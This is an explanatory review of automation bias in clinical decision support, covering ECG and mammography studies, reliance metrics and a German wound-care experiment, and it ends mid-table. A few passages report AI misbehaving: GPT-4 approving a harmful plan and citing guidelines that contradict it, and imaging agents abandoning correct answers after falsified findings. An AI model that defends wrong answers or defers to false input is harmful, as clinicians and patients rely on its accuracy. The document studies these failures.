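# Automation bias in clinical decision support: why clinicians agree with wrong AI recommendations, and what reduces it

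## What automation bias is and how clinicians review AI recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking and judging for oneself. Psychologists studying airline pilots named it in the 1990s. It has become a concern in medicine because software now proposes diagnoses and treatments, which a doctor or nurse then accepts or rejects. The software is usually right, and clinicians do well to accept its recommendation when it is. When it is wrong, the main concern is that clinicians will accept an answer they would not have given on their own.

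In 2016, all 31 primary care centres in Region Kronoberg, southern Sweden, used electrocardiogram (ECG) machines with a built-in program that read the heart tracing and proposed a diagnosis. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined six months of tracings that the program had labelled as one of these two rhythm disorders, for which doctors often prescribe blood thinners to prevent strokes. Specialists reread all 988 tracings and found 89 labels wrong, about half of them because extra heartbeats had made the rhythm irregular. The primary care doctor's own interpretation was on record for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of those cases the doctor had accepted the program's mistake. Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need. None had a major bleed, and five later received the right diagnosis.

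The ECG program is a simple clinical decision support system, meaning software that gives a clinician a recommendation about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. The reviewer is the doctor who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision.

Some of the 36 doctors might have made the same mistake from the bare tracing, so their errors don't necessarily show automation bias. Lindow and colleagues point out that several of the false labels were hard to spot and that nobody can expect deep ECG skill from a generalist. Separating bias from ordinary error requires readings made without the computer. Tsai and colleagues collected such readings in an earlier randomised trial, which Lindow and colleagues summarise. Hospital residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without. Where the computer was right, its interpretation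 raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%. Where it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. The residents would have misread 43% of those tracings anyway, so only the additional nine percentage points of error can count as automation bias.

### The steps of a review

A clinician reviews an AI recommendation in five steps, which together may take a few seconds in a busy clinic. The clinician receives the recommendation, forms a judgement about the patient if they haven't already, compares the two, checks the recommendation against other evidence or skips that check, and decides.

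Doctors in Kronoberg received each ECG tracing with a computer program's diagnosis attached. A doctor might read the tracing before the diagnosis, or see "atrial fibrillation" first and read the tracing with that in mind. A doctor who disagreed with the program could look for P waves, the small bumps before each heartbeat that are absent in atrial fibrillation, or ask a cardiologist. Doctors asked a cardiologist in nine of the misread cases, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis in all nine. Half of the patients with a wrong diagnosis had come in for a routine visit and only 3% for palpitations, so most doctors had little information from the patient to help them check the program's diagnosis.

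An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two explanations. People may act without looking for other information, skipping every step of the review between the first and the last. Or they may notice the contrary evidence but discount it in favour of the automated source.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital medication error that fits the second explanation. A doctor had ordered Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but a member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order system, so the screen of the ward's drug cabinet listed diltiazem. The nurse noticed that the screen disagreed with the handwritten entry on the medication record, and trusted the screen. By the next morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow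 pulse. The cabinet was not a decision support system, because it only displayed what a person had entered, but the way the nurse's review failed is relevant to such systems too. A reminder to check the other source would not have helped her, because she had already compared the two.

Clinicians can also fail to use evidence that accumulates over many patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two online experiments with 223 doctors, which Khusainov (2026) describes for the Russian news site Medical Insider. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system labelled each fictitious patient as more or less responsive to the drug, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. They often followed the labels even though the outcomes contradicted them, and in one experiment they failed to recognise that the drug had no effect.

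An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. It occurs at the start of the review, when no recommendation arrives to prompt a check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnostic reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had included many AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a screening clinic.

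Some systems explicitly report that a case is normal instead of just giving no alert. A clinician who accepts such a report when it is wrong makes an error with elements of both commission and omission, because they follow a recommendation and so miss a disease. According to a 2019 paper, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest in this situation.

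The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may also look less closely at an AI output that reinforces what they already suspect. If the clinician and the system are wrong in the same way, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. This is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and it would lead to the same mistake if the second opinion came from a colleague.

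### Complacency and anchoring

Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little because one does not expect it to fail. Authors sometimes use the term loosely alongside automation bias, which overlaps with it but concerns whether the person's answer or the system's prevails. The nurse at the drug cabinet was not complacent in this sense, because she caught the discrepancy. A radiologist who only glances at the hundredth scan of the day because the software was right about the other ninety-nine is complacent, whatever the software reports about that scan. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. The first condition suggests that better software may not solve the problem, because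 a more accurate system makes fewer errors but its users may well catch a smaller share of them.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. A referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis can anchor a specialist even when no automation is involved. When a clinician sees a recommendation before forming a view, anchoring and automation bias both favor accepting it, and it is impossible to tell from the final decision alone which of them influenced the clinician.

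In one experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. Sánchez takes this to mean that over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice under uncertainty, which seems a fair reading. The result is evidence against any special deference to machines, at least among those physicians. It does not establish anchoring, though, because the experiment varied the source of the advice, and anchoring depends on what clinicians see first. The machine still matters in practice, because a decision support system can offer advice on every patient and few clinicians have a human expert available for each one.

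### Before modern AI

Research on automation bias began in aviation. By the 1990s, cockpit computers did much of the work of detecting and diagnosing faults, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how this affected pilots. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues gave what became the standard definition: errors of omission and commission that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the definition treats the automated cue as one of the many that people use.

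Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert display falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. The article suggests that self-doubt may explain this better than trust in the computer, since pilots who have not followed events closely may assume that the computer has detected something they missed. Clinicians who take over a patient mid-shift are in much the same position.

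Skitka's report to NASA includes a cleaner test, with 80 students in place of pilots. The students tracked a moving target, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, against 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

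The aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided students, so taking the aid away would have made them worse. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They knew that the gauges never failed but still followed the aid against them, so overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain their behavior.

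*Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, dates the first report of a computer-read ECG to 1960 and says experts still found the accuracy of such readings unsatisfactory half a century later. In a 1995 study described by Lindow and colleagues, Hillson and colleagues tested primary care physicians on simulated cases. The computer's reading made the physicians more accurate and cut their reading time by a quarter, but on two tracings where it had the rhythm wrong, only 24% and 10% of them corrected it. Physicians left a smaller share of errors uncorrected in a study of hospital records. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) found 382 patients whose ECGs a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. The ordering physician failed to correct the reading for 92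 of them (24%), and 39 patients received inappropriate drugs. The Kronoberg doctors missed errors at about twice that rate. Lindow and colleagues note that the earlier hospital studies did not rely on primary care physicians, which may explain some of the gap.

Computer-aided mammography followed in the late 1990s. The software marked suspicious spots on a breast X-ray and left the diagnosis to the radiologist. An ECG program that prints the name of a disease mainly encourages errors of commission, but marks on an image also encourage errors of omission, because an unmarked area can look as if it has already been checked.

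In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt systematically reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and research on human-computer interaction. Their pooled estimate, as reported by Ethical Psychology (2026), was that erroneous advice from a clinical decision support system raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians would get 20% of a set of cases wrong unaided, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. PSQH also cites the review's finding that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for erroneous advice between 6% and 11% of the time. Both figures are still widely cited, but they describe older software, most of which gave short fixed outputs such as an alert or a label.

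### Image classifiers, chatbots and the "final filter"

The direct successors to those mammography programs are image classifiers trained on very large sets of scans, and they generally help. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at that spot on the scan.

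Decision support now also includes general chatbots, which give a conclusion together with an argument for it. Sánchez observes that checking such an answer takes much the same reasoning as working out the case from scratch. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in that review, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is unclear why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little, but one possibility is that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be the opposite error to automation bias.

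*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) records an exchange that shows how chatbots can add to the problem of automation bias. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal brain infection, in a patient with HIV. The plan was fluent and well organised, but two of its recommendations could have seriously harmed the patient. One was to start HIV drugs within two weeks, which a randomised trial had shown to increase deaths. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to check the plan, and it approved. When they asked for a reference on the timing of the HIV drugs, GPT-4 cited World Health Organization guidelines that strongly advise against starting so early. It changed its answer only after they named the trial.

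Far more capable models have replaced both of these, and a present-day chatbot might well get this case right, but its answers are hard to review whatever its error rate. A doctor who doubts the label on an ECG printout goes back to the tracing. A doctor who doubts a chatbot can ask it to explain, but that check relies on the system under review, which may give a persuasive defence of a wrong answer. Schwartz and colleagues also expected errors of omission, such as a plan for a bloodstream infection that never mentions removing the infected catheter. A missing line in an otherwise good plan is probably harder to notice than a missing mark on an X-ray.

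Health systems still rely on clinicians to review AI recommendations. AHRQ describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer, the "final filter" for the software's output, and adds that people are not always effective or consistent in that role. In most settings a named clinician is still responsible for the decision, though there are exceptions, such as a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images.

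Clinicians may face legal liability whether they follow AI advice or reject it. Legal scholars whom Schwartz and colleagues cite concluded that physicians who follow AI advice against the accepted standard of care can probably be held liable for the harm. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research which found that doctors who go against the AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received the first claims that name AI as a possible factor in a patient's care, according to a September 2026 article that Sánchez cites. The article's author advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving reasons other than that the system made it.

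## Measuring false agreement and when it does harm

The false agreement rate is the share of wrong AI recommendations that a reviewer accepts. The Kronoberg doctors accepted 36 of 77 wrong ECG labels, a rate of 47%. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an experiment on a diagnostic task in wound care, uses the false agreement rate to measure automation bias. The rate doesn't measure how many mistakes the software caused clinicians to make, and it excludes every case in which the software was right, so researchers also use several other measures.

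### One example and several measures

Suppose a clinician reviews 100 X-rays with two possible answers, fracture or no fracture. The AI is right in 80 of them, and the clinician alone would be right in 70. The cases fall into four groups:

| | Clinician right alone | Clinician wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 |

When the clinician and the AI agree, the clinician has no reason to change, so 56 cases end right and 6 end wrong. They disagree in the other 38. The clinician switches to the AI's wrong answer in 5 of the 14 cases where only the clinician was right, and to its right answer in 12 of the 24 where only the AI was right. With the AI, the clinician gets 77 cases right, counting the 56 where both were right, the 12 helpful switches, and the 9 where the clinician kept a right answer that the AI contradicted.

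The AI made 20 errors, and the clinician ended up agreeing with 11 of them, a false agreement rate of 55%. The clinician would have made six of those 11 errors without the AI.

The other five are harmful switches, in which the clinician gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. Their rate depends on which cases are counted. They make up 36% of the 14 cases in which such a switch was possible, 25% of the AI's 20 errors, and 5% of all cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, gives an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 harmful switches in 560 assessments. Those 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate must have been higher among those in which a harmful switch was possible. The experts also made 29 helpful switches, so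 they lost nine more right answers than they gained by changing their minds.

The accuracy drop is the difference between unaided and assisted accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. The clinician in the example would get 14 of those 20 cases right alone (70%) and gets 9 right with the AI (45%), a drop of 25 percentage points.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that apply only when the reviewer and the AI disagree:

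- Relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the AI right. In the example this is 12/24, or 50%.
- Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against a wrong AI answer ÷ cases where the reviewer was first right and the AI wrong. In the example this is 9/14, or 64%.

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the reviewer and the AI agree, because a shared answer doesn't show whether the reviewer relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The two measures need to be read together, since a reviewer who always ignores the AI would score 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance.

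Counting how often the reviewer agrees with the AI can be badly misleading. In the 100 cases, the clinician accepted 11 wrong recommendations and rejected 12 right ones. Yet their final answers match the AI's in 79 cases, and the AI is right in 80, so the clinician appears to trust the AI almost exactly as much as it deserves. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the range of results that a given level of agreement allows. By its formula, a reviewer who accepts 79% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 80% of the time could be anywhere from 59% to 99% accurate, depending on which recommendations they reject.

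Studies also define "over-reliance" differently, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. One definition counts any acceptance of a wrong recommendation, which gives 11 cases in the example. Another counts only those where the person was right at first, which gives 5. Two studies could therefore observe identical behavior and publish figures that differ by a factor of two.

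### What each study design can measure

Most of these measures require knowing what the reviewer would have decided without the AI, and only some experiments collect that information.

| Measure | Value in the example | Decide first, then see the AI | AI shown at once | Separate control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement rate | 55% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful switching | 5 cases | Yes | No | No |
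| Accuracy drop | 25 points | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| Relative self-reliance | 64% | Yes | No | No |

In a decide-first experiment, participants commit to an answer, see the AI's recommendation and then answer again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of it with 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. The participants diagnosed 21 photographs of children's eardrums as normal, acutely infected or filled with fluid. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI but one of the researchers had made up. The suggestions were wrong for three photographs, so participants made 777 decisions with wrong advice.

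Of those 777 decisions, 585 ended wrong. This 75% is an upper limit on the false agreement rate, because with three possible diagnoses a clinician could reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In 411 of the 585 cases (about 70%), the same clinician had already been wrong unaided. In the other 174, the clinician had been right and changed their answer. Clinicians kept a right answer in 148 cases, so relative self-reliance was 46% (148 of 322). In 44 cases they moved from a wrong answer to the right one despite the wrong suggestion. Overall, the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy on the three photographs from 41% to 25%.

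Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the decide-first design differs from many real decisions, which include no independent judgement before the AI's answer arrives, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. Someone who has just written down "benign" may be reluctant to change it a few seconds later. This could help explain why dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), had a relative self-reliance of 86% but a relative AI reliance of only 10%. Decide-first experiments may therefore underestimate false agreement in clinics where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

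A study that shows the AI's answer at once is closer to how that kind of clinic works. The researcher can then count how many wrong recommendations clinicians accept, but cannot tell how many of those clinicians would have erred without the AI.

Another way to estimate the AI's average effect is to add a separate control arm, in which one group of clinicians, or the same clinicians on a comparable set of cases, works without the AI. The difference in accuracy between the arms is the average effect. The ECG trial by Tsai and colleagues used this design, so we cannot tell from it how many residents changed their minds. The nine-point drop in their accuracy when the computer was wrong might consist of nine harmful switches per hundred readings, or of twelve harmful switches and three from a wrong answer to the right one. The comparison also depends on the two sets of cases being equally hard.

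All three designs can mislead if participants never look at the recommendation. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) ran into this problem in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a small test of AI agents that read medical images. The agents first gave an answer and could then consult a tool that returned a false finding. One model abandoned its correct answer in 37.5% of the eligible cases in which it saw the false finding. The rate across all eligible cases was only 20%, because the model never called the tool in nearly half of them and so appeared to resist the false finding. Hospital records could mislead in the same way, because a doctor who never opened the software's report would appear to have resisted it.

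### When following the AI lowers accuracy

Whether an AI helps overall depends on how often it is right and on what reviewers do in each situation:

assisted accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·w

Here a is the AI's accuracy, c is the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right, and w is the clinician's accuracy when the AI is wrong. In the example, a is 80%, c is 68/80, or 85%, and w is 9/20, or 45%. Assisted accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 77%. The clinician alone would be 70% accurate, so the AI helps, even though the clinician accepts more than half of its errors.

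Setting assisted accuracy equal to unaided accuracy, h, and solving for a gives the break-even point:

break-even AI accuracy = (h − w) / (c − w)

In the example this is (0.70 − 0.45) / (0.85 − 0.45), or 62.5%. If the AI is right more often than that, the clinician does better with it.

Now suppose the hospital introduces a stern warning about AI errors, and the clinician becomes half as likely to switch in either direction. The false agreement rate falls from 55% to 42.5%, and relative self-reliance rises from 64% to 82%. Both measures improve, but accuracy falls because the warning prevents an average of 6 helpful switches and only 2.5 harmful ones.

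| AI accuracy | Clinician alone | With the AI | With the AI and half the switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 77% | 73.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |

With an AI that is right only half the time, the same warning raises accuracy. In both rows, it moves accuracy closer to the 70% the clinician would reach alone. Making the clinician generally more reluctant to follow advice shrinks the gains and losses in the same proportion, so the break-even point stays at 62.5%. To lower it, the warning would have to make the clinician better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

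Many experiments resemble the bottom row because researchers need enough errors to study, and collecting them from a highly accurate system would take thousands of cases. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they chose 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. In the group that saw the AI's answers without explanations, accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5% unaided to 53.9%. That group had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. If people had behaved the same way with the AI at its true accuracy, and had found the reviews it got right and those it got wrong equally hard, its advice would have raised their accuracy to about 65% instead of lowering it.

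Clinical experiments often include fewer AI errors, but still many. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, the supposed AI was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. Such studies can give a fair estimate of c and w, but their overall accuracy figures don't predict accuracy in a hospital whose software errs less often.

Even the estimates of c and w may not hold in practice. Complacency could make w lower than in an experiment where the AI is often wrong. This would raise the false agreement rate, though the total harm might still be small. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the clinician in the example caught none of its errors, the clinician would still be right in about 81% of cases, as long as c stayed at 85%.

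The break-even formula also assumes that the reviewer, working alone, is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. This is often false, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. Hedman's participants were 67% accurate unaided on the photographs that came with a right suggestion, but only 41% accurate on the three that came with a wrong one. A safer method is to compare gains and losses in accuracy directly. The break-even point is then the loss when the AI is wrong, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain when it is right. The participants gained 16 percentage points when the suggestion was right and lost 16 when it was wrong, so the AI would have broken even at 50% accuracy. The simpler formula, applied to their overall unaided accuracy of 64%, gives 67%.

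Other studies give lower thresholds. Tsai's residents gained 15 points when given correct ECG interpretations and lost 9 when given wrong ones, so the break-even point was 37.5%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a decide-first study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the break-even point was only 26%. For the students in that study, who lost 9.6 points to wrong feedback, it was 42%. About 91% of the Kronoberg program's labels for the two rhythm disorders were right. On these figures, an AI would have to be very poor to lower its users' overall accuracy.

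But accuracy counts all errors equally, even though some harm patients more than others. In the 100-case example, the AI prevents 12 errors and causes 5. If the errors it causes were on average more than 2.4 times as harmful as the ones it prevents, it would do more harm than good. That could happen if the AI tended to catch hairline cracks in toes and miss spinal fractures. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) go further in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, arguing that reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians. For example, a tool may predict a patient's risk of deterioration, while the doctor has to decide what to do about it. Measuring how often doctors agree with the prediction would reveal little about whether patients got better care.

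### Whether any wrong advice would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that experiments with errors planted in the AI advice, including a trial with doctors in Pakistan, show an effect that wrong information from any source would have. Doctors given a wrong laboratory result also make more mistakes, and nobody would call this laboratory bias. If the objection is right, a drop in accuracy after wrong AI advice does not show that people defer to machines in particular.

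*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. The study included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less expertise in reading chest X-rays. Each participant reviewed eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from "CHEST-AI" and half that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The researchers described both sources as performing on a par with experts. For each participant, six randomly chosen cases came with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice.

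The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no less likely to follow it. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI did not significantly affect the accuracy of the radiologists or the other physicians. Both groups did much better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, the radiologists by about 40% and the other physicians by about 38%. Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice. On average, physicians were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so many may have had doubts that they did not act on.

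The result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the narrow question of whether the machine label causes the error, but the experiment's design limits that support. There was no unaided group, so it's unclear how many of the errors the advice caused. The researchers also counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead, so "accuracy" on those cases was the rate of disagreement. Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label.

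*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, did find that the label had an effect. All the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from an AI. This suggests they were somewhat more willing to follow a machine, but they never saw it make a mistake, and people tend to forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's. Roy and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their AI agents. The strongest model abandoned a right answer in 10 of 13 cases when a false claim came from a "radiologist", and in 1 of 13 when it came from a tool. The label may not be the reason, because the claims also reached the agents in different ways. AI agents are also a poor guide to how doctors behave.

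The timing of the advice might matter even if the label doesn't. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, whereas software may present its answer first and lead them to look for evidence that confirms it.

A deeper version of the objection is that being willing to follow wrong advice can be sensible. If the clinician with the 100 X-rays cannot tell which recommendations are wrong but knows that the AI is right more often than they are, their best policy is to accept every recommendation. They would get 80 cases right, three more than before, even though their false agreement rate would be 100% and their relative self-reliance would be zero. A high false agreement rate is therefore not enough to show that someone has reasoned badly.

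Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the goal should be calibrated reliance, which means accepting recommendations when they are likely to be right and rejecting them when they are likely to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this idea by comparing real people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. The framework separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss due to failing to tell good advice from bad. The example roughly illustrates this separation. A clinician who always picked the right side in a disagreement would score 94, since only the six shared errors would remain. The actual clinician switched in 17 of the 38 disagreements, though the AI was right in 24. Had they chosen the best 17 cases to switch, they would have scored 87. They therefore lost 7 right answers by switching too rarely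 and another 10 by choosing the wrong cases. Overall, the clinician followed the AI too rarely, even though they agreed with more than half of its errors.

The objection is strong where reviewers have no good way to check a recommendation, but much weaker where they have one and skip it. Hedman's participants saw a still photograph that most of them would have misread alone, and they had no further test to consult. Skitka's students followed the automated aid against gauges they knew to be accurate, which can't be justified as sensible advice-taking.

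Calibrated reliance also changes how one judges a system. HealthManagement's *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a related article in which Rodman and Zwaan argue that a biased AI model is not automatically defective, and that it is better to ask whether the clinician and the AI together outperform human reasoning alone. The clinician in the example meets that standard, scoring 77 with the AI and 70 without it, but the AI alone would have scored 80.

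### When the AI alone is more accurate

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They limit the claim to cognitive work, such as taking a patient's history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease.

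With two possible answers, a reviewer improves on the AI only if more than half of their rejections are right. The clinician in the example rejected 21 recommendations and was right about 9 of them, so the review produced three fewer correct answers than the AI alone. Improving on the AI gets harder as the AI gets more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a reviewer who rejects recommendations more than twice as often as the AI errs is certain to do worse than the AI alone. For example, if the AI is right 95% of the time, even a highly skilled reviewer will lower its accuracy by rejecting more than one recommendation in ten.

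*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results where the people had been better than the AI, but where the AI had been better, the pair did significantly worse than the AI alone. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it fits this pattern.

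Emanuel and his co-authors blame algorithm aversion and deskilling. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Deskilling is the loss of ability that may follow when physicians leave a task to software. Algorithm aversion is the reverse of automation bias, but one person can have both. The clinician in the example accepts 11 wrong recommendations and rejects 12 right ones. Training aimed only at accepting fewer wrong recommendations could easily lead the clinician to reject more right ones.

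The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. In a simulation someone has already gathered and written down the relevant facts, while in a clinic the patient may leave out the crucial symptom. The essay also acknowledges that a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, for instance on cases with atypical features, and that language models can still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

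The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His doubt is about what patients want, and it could be justified even if the essay is right about accuracy. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji gives a different reason for caution, drawn from medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement.

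The essay's argument is most convincing for tasks like the 100 X-rays, where the clinician and the AI see the same image and the AI reads it better. A clinician who has examined the patient, or who can order another test, knows things that the AI does not, so their rejections of its advice are more likely to be right. The average result of 106 experiments cannot show how often that happens on a ward, because participants in many of the experiments had only the case and the AI's answer.

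## The German wound-care experiment

Clinicians differ widely in how many wrong recommendations they accept. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, a team led by Florian Kücking of Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences looked for personal characteristics that might explain the differences. Other researchers had linked automation bias to time pressure, heavy workloads and complicated systems, so the team kept these out of the experiment and gave 210 nurses and physicians one simple task.

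The participants looked at photographs of chronic wounds and decided whether the edge of each wound was macerated. Maceration is the swelling and softening of tissue after long contact with fluid, as happens to skin under a wet plaster, and can be a sign that a wound is not healing properly. Participants first judged six images without AI, and the team calls their accuracy on these images diagnostic performance. They then judged six images that came with AI recommendations, three of which were wrong. They knew they would see recommendations, but nobody had told them that any could be wrong. Finally, they answered questions about themselves and rated how effective, efficient and useful they found the system.

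The team emailed invitations to 1,893 German hospitals and recruited registered nurses from degree programmes at Osnabrück's two universities. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 333 people took part, and the 210 who gave complete answers made up the sample. Nine in ten worked with hospital inpatients.

On average, the participants' false agreement rate was about 39%. It varied a good deal with training and gender but hardly at all with profession or age:

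| Group | People | Mean false agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| No certified wound-care training | 120 | 45.8% |
| Certified wound-care training | 90 | 29.1% |
| Men | 90 | 44.4% |
| Women | 120 | 34.3% |
| Nurses | 133 | 39.4% |
| Physicians | 77 | 37.5% |
| Aged 39 or younger | 71 | 37.6% |
| Aged 40 or older | 139 | 39.9% |

Participants could also answer "not sure", which the team counted as half an acceptance, so these rates are not exactly the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted. Someone who was unsure about all three images would have a rate of 50% without having accepted anything. The findings were the same when the team counted only right and wrong answers.

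### What the regression adds

The groups in the table overlap, since a certified nurse may also be a woman over 40. The team therefore used a regression, which estimates how much the false agreement rate differs with each factor when the others are equal:

predicted false agreement rate = 0.600 − 0.247 × diagnostic performance + 0.025 × perceived benefit − 0.125 if certified − 0.091 if a physician − 0.079 if a woman

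Diagnostic performance ranges from 0 (no images right) to 1 (all six right). Perceived benefit combines the three ratings of the system, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The team does not say whether it averaged or added them, but only an average fits the published results. Age had a coefficient of practically zero, so the formula above leaves it out.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Difference in the false agreement rate |
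|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic performance | −0.247 | −0.406 to −0.088 | 4 points lower for each extra image right out of six |
| Certified training | −0.125 | −0.196 to −0.055 | 12.5 points lower |
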